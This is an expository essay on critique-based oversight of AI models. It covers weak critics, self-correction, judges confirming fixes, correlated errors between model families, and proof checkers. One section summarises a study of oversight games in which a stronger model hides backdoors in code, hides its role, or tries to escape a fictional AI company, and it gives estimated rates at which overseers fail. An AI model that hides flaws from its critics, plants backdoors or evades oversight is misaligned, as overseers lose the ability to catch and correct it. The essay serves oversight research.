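Training can keep a critic up to date, but it can't guarantee that the critic will be as capable as the policy. The only model that developers trust may be an older, weaker one, and people are already the weaker party on some tasks. Critique-based oversight can still work under those conditions if three premises hold:

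- **Finding:** the critic finds the important errors.
- **Confirming:** a judge, who may be a person or another model, can tell that the critic is right.
- **Improving:** acting on the confirmed critiques makes the policy better.

An error is removed only if the critic finds it, the judge confirms it, and revision or training then corrects it. If each stage succeeds on 80% of the errors that reach it, about half of all errors remain. The failures described so far violate different assumptions.

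| Failure | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|
| The critic accepts a proof that leaves out a case | Finding |
| The critic has the same false belief as the policy | Finding, and also confirming if the judge has it too |
| The critic rejects a faulty answer but blames a sound step | Confirming |
| False alarms are so common that people stop reading | Confirming |
| The policy keeps its answer despite an accurate critique | Improving |
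| The policy learns to make errors that the critic misses | Improving, and then finding |

A weak critic's most obvious problem is finding errors, but people who edit a critic's comments mainly help confirm that the errors it reports are real. Even so, some weak critics do help stronger models.

### Weak critics of strong models

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* argues that a weak critic can help a strong model without solving the task or listing every error. The critic only has to suggest a direction that isn't misleading, such as checking a boundary case, and the strong model can do the rest. In the first experiment, which involved no training, a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it.

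Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, was paired with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic on GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Qwen3-8B was paired with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In the right-hand columns, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

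| Test | One attempt, no critique | One attempt, weak critique | 16 attempts, no critique | 16 attempts, weak critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The AIME critic solved only 40% of the problems itself in one attempt, so the critics were weaker. But the gain on AIME was only two problems out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, the large gain appears only with 16 attempts, and random guessing among four options would score 99% with that many. The critiques could therefore have raised the score just by making the answers more varied.

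The gain on IFEval is substantial, but the critiques may not account for all of it. With a critique, the strong model wrote two answers per attempt, while the baseline model wrote one. The team didn't test the strong model revising without a critique.

Another comparison suggests that much of the gain on IFEval comes from revision itself. Where possible, the researchers picked a critique that had led the model to spoil a correct answer, then reused it with other first answers to the same problem. Even with these "worst" critiques, the score over 16 attempts was 88.0%, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.9% with the "best" critiques. The quality of the critique mattered more on GPQA Diamond, where the score was 83.3% with the worst critiques and 92.4% with the best. The team used the correct answers to pick both kinds, so a critique that happened to name the right option could have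 counted as one of the best.

The researchers then trained strong models to improve without needing a critique. Each round has five steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak critic criticizes each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer.
4. The program keeps a critique if the revised answer is correct and a separate check rates the critique as relevant and useful.
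5. The strong model learns to predict the words of its first answer as it would if it had seen the critique.

In step 5, training reduces the difference between two sets of probabilities for each next token:

KL( P(token | question, answer so far) ‖ P(token | question, critique, answer so far) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. The second set stays fixed during an update, so the model without the critique moves towards the model with it.

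Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a second test, Qwen3-4B was trained on 129 science questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. Its accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, but fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The paper reports the peak, so the lasting gain on science questions may be close to zero.

Step 4 also limits what the training results can show about oversight. It uses known correct answers to decide which critiques to keep, but overseers don't have such answers when a task is too hard for them to judge. The study therefore doesn't test the confirming premise. The filter also accepts critiques of answers that were already correct, so a critic could regularly pass it without finding any errors.

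### Helping without finding the error

Suppose a policy gets 100 answers wrong and would correct 40 of them if asked to recheck its work. A critic that writes "check your reasoning" on every answer would reduce the errors to 60 without finding any. It wouldn't need to judge the revised answers either, because the policy decides what to change. The policy needed a critic only for the 60 errors that remain.

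*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from someone else. This gap averaged 64.5% on the study's scale. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average, although the word gives no information about what is wrong.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revisions with and without feedback to separate the effect of a critique from that of a second attempt. A model inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult requests. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so the command would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the faulty answers with different amounts of feedback. The table gives the share of errors they fixed.

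| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That a problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini fixed most of the errors without help, so crediting the critic with every successful revision would greatly overstate its contribution, especially for a strong policy. The feedback was also always accurate, because the model that inserted each error also wrote the feedback on it, whereas a real weak critic would have to find the errors first.

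The quality of a revision can also depend more on the policy than on the critic. When Kim and colleagues replaced a small critic with a larger one, a judge rated the new critiques more highly, but the same policy's writing did not improve much more on average. When they gave the same critiques to a larger policy, it followed them more closely and its writing improved more.

A fairer test of a weak critic would have the policy revise its work once without help, then count how many of the remaining errors the critic could identify. The experiments with weak critics don't measure this. They support the improving premise for errors the policy can already recognize, but they don't settle the finding premise for errors it can't.

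### Can the judge tell?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognize a successful correction. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the inserted error only when it received feedback. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the revisions made with and without feedback, but did not see the feedback. It preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. For similar pairs written by Qwen3-8B, whose errors were easier for the judge to see, the figure was 80.9%.

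A model tends to be worse at judging fixes for errors that it struggles to fix itself. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. It picked the correct revision in 87.7% of cases when it had fixed the same error without feedback, and in 72.2% when it had needed feedback. If the same model is both critic and judge, the confirming premise is therefore most likely to fail on the errors that the model had trouble finding.

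Critiques can make the judge's task much easier, though. In a separate check, a judge received an explanation of the inserted error and had to decide whether a revision had fixed it. Its decisions agreed closely with those of human annotators (kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). This fits the argument that confirming a specific error is easier than finding it. But the explanations were all true, so the check doesn't show whether the judge would have rejected a convincing false one. With feedback from real conversations, where the explanation was often incomplete, kappa was only 0.24.

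### When accurate criticism isn't enough

Even finding and confirming every error doesn't guarantee improvement. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it could see, often along with a full solution.

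Accuracy rose quickly at first but levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the good feedback. On AIME problems, even the best models remained 15–25 points short. The team attributed most of the persistent errors to models failing to use clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned repeatedly to one or two wrong options.

Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when the feedback included detailed explanations, but only about 47% when it was just told that its answer was wrong. Correcting hard mistakes therefore seems to require a critic that can explain them.

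These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better. The experiment also involved revision without training, and repeated training on accurate critiques might overcome some of the resistance.

### Critics with the same blind spots

Using a critic as strong as the policy would avoid some of these problems, but its errors may be too similar to the policy's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity by asking how often two models are right or wrong together, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

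similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. The study's full measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

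In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

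A weaker model with different strengths can still help improve a stronger one. In another experiment, the team trained strong models on labels from weaker models that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weak models' 79.2%. The improvement was larger on tasks where the two models' errors differed more.

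Some of that improvement appears to come from knowledge that the strong models lacked. Strong models trained on the weak model's labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the weak model got right but a strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. The weak models supplied labels rather than critiques, so the result supports using a different kind of critic but doesn't show how many errors it would find.

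Lu and colleagues tested different solvers and verifiers more directly. Like Song and colleagues, they measured how much accuracy rises when a verifier filters out answers it judges wrong. Accuracy rose most when the solver and verifier came from different model families and least when a model checked its own answers.

Training models to reason widened this difference. It raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by an average of 35.4 points and made them more useful for verifying other families' work, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The best reviewer for a developer's model may therefore be a competitor's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports this idea, since it found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

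### How much does a different family help?

A critic's accuracy can matter more than its independence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* shows why with a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

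The first term is the overlap we would expect if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose a policy accepts 20% of false claims and developers can choose among three critics. The correlations below are close to the study's averages, but the rest of the example is invented.

| Critic | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the policy | Both models wrong | Share of the policy's errors missed |
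|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| Other family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| Other family, less accurate | 35% | 0.26 | 12.0% | 60% |

Switching to a critic from a different model family than the policy helps if the new critic is as accurate as the old one. A much less accurate critic misses more of the policy's errors, even though it is more independent of the policy.

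The researchers compared pairs from 15 open models. They applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to judge whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they were from the same family and 8.9% when they were from different families. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so using different families didn't help. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is more informative than checking who developed the models.

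These results look less favourable to mixed families than Lu's, but the models in this study judged fixed claims separately, while Lu's verifiers read another model's reasoning. A verifier may find a familiar line of argument especially convincing, which would give a critic from another family a larger advantage in Lu's task.

The study also offers a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. Researchers ask both models about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts were false, and this test could prove an error rate of at least 2–11%. The test can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

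### Overseeing a model that tries to win

A vague critique helps only if the policy uses it to look for its own mistakes, which a policy trying to hide a flaw has no reason to do. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this harder case as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a usually stronger opponent, Houdini.

They gave each model separate skill ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

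1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. The team then estimated how each rating changes with general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a player is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

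The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role from the other players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge that its side is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide harmful behaviour in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

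Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

The estimates allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and both roles' ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard has a 76% chance in each and a 58% chance overall. With four steps of 100 points, the overall chance falls to 52%.

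These calculations assume that the steps are independent and that successful oversight produces a model that can be trusted as the next overseer. For the four games, Engels and colleagues also assumed that skill keeps rising along the fitted lines without levelling off. They instructed the models to act as opponents, and a model that training had made deceptive may behave differently.

Backdoor Code is the game closest to a critic's work. Stronger opponents won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models' natural errors are harder to catch. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. The 10% estimate is therefore a poor guide to what share of errors a code reviewer would catch,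 although it shows how quickly a small disadvantage could grow under the model's assumptions.

### What tools and proof checkers can take over

Some checks don't become less reliable as the policy gets stronger. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, anyone can run the program on that input and see. Running it replaces most of the judge's work, but someone still has to find the input and know what the program should have done.

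Proof checkers such as Lean accept a formal proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to search the proof for logical errors or trust the model that wrote it. A weak overseer can rely on the result even if the proof is far beyond its understanding. The overseer still has to check whether the formal statement, including the definitions it uses, expresses the intended claim, but this is much easier because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

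Small differences can still change the meaning completely. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point. The second omits that condition and is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third swaps "there is" and "for every", so it requires only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. Choosing x = y proves this immediately, and Lean would accept the proof even though it does not establish the original theorem.

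Developers often use language models to catch such mistakes. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system in which a model compares the informal theorem with the Lean statement clause by clause, then looks for conditions that the Lean statement added. In *FaithSieve* (2026), a model scores whether the two versions agree on details such as the objects involved and the direction of each implication. Both systems narrow the critic's task, but the critic can still miss errors within it.

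Translation is a particular problem when the goal is to find errors in a proof written in ordinary language. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that converts students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the system unfaithful to the student's meaning on about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) and about 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose and multiplying matrices whose dimensions didn't match. Lean couldn't process the faulty statement, so the system kept changing it until it compiled. These changes corrected the mistake, so Lean checked a step the student hadn't written.
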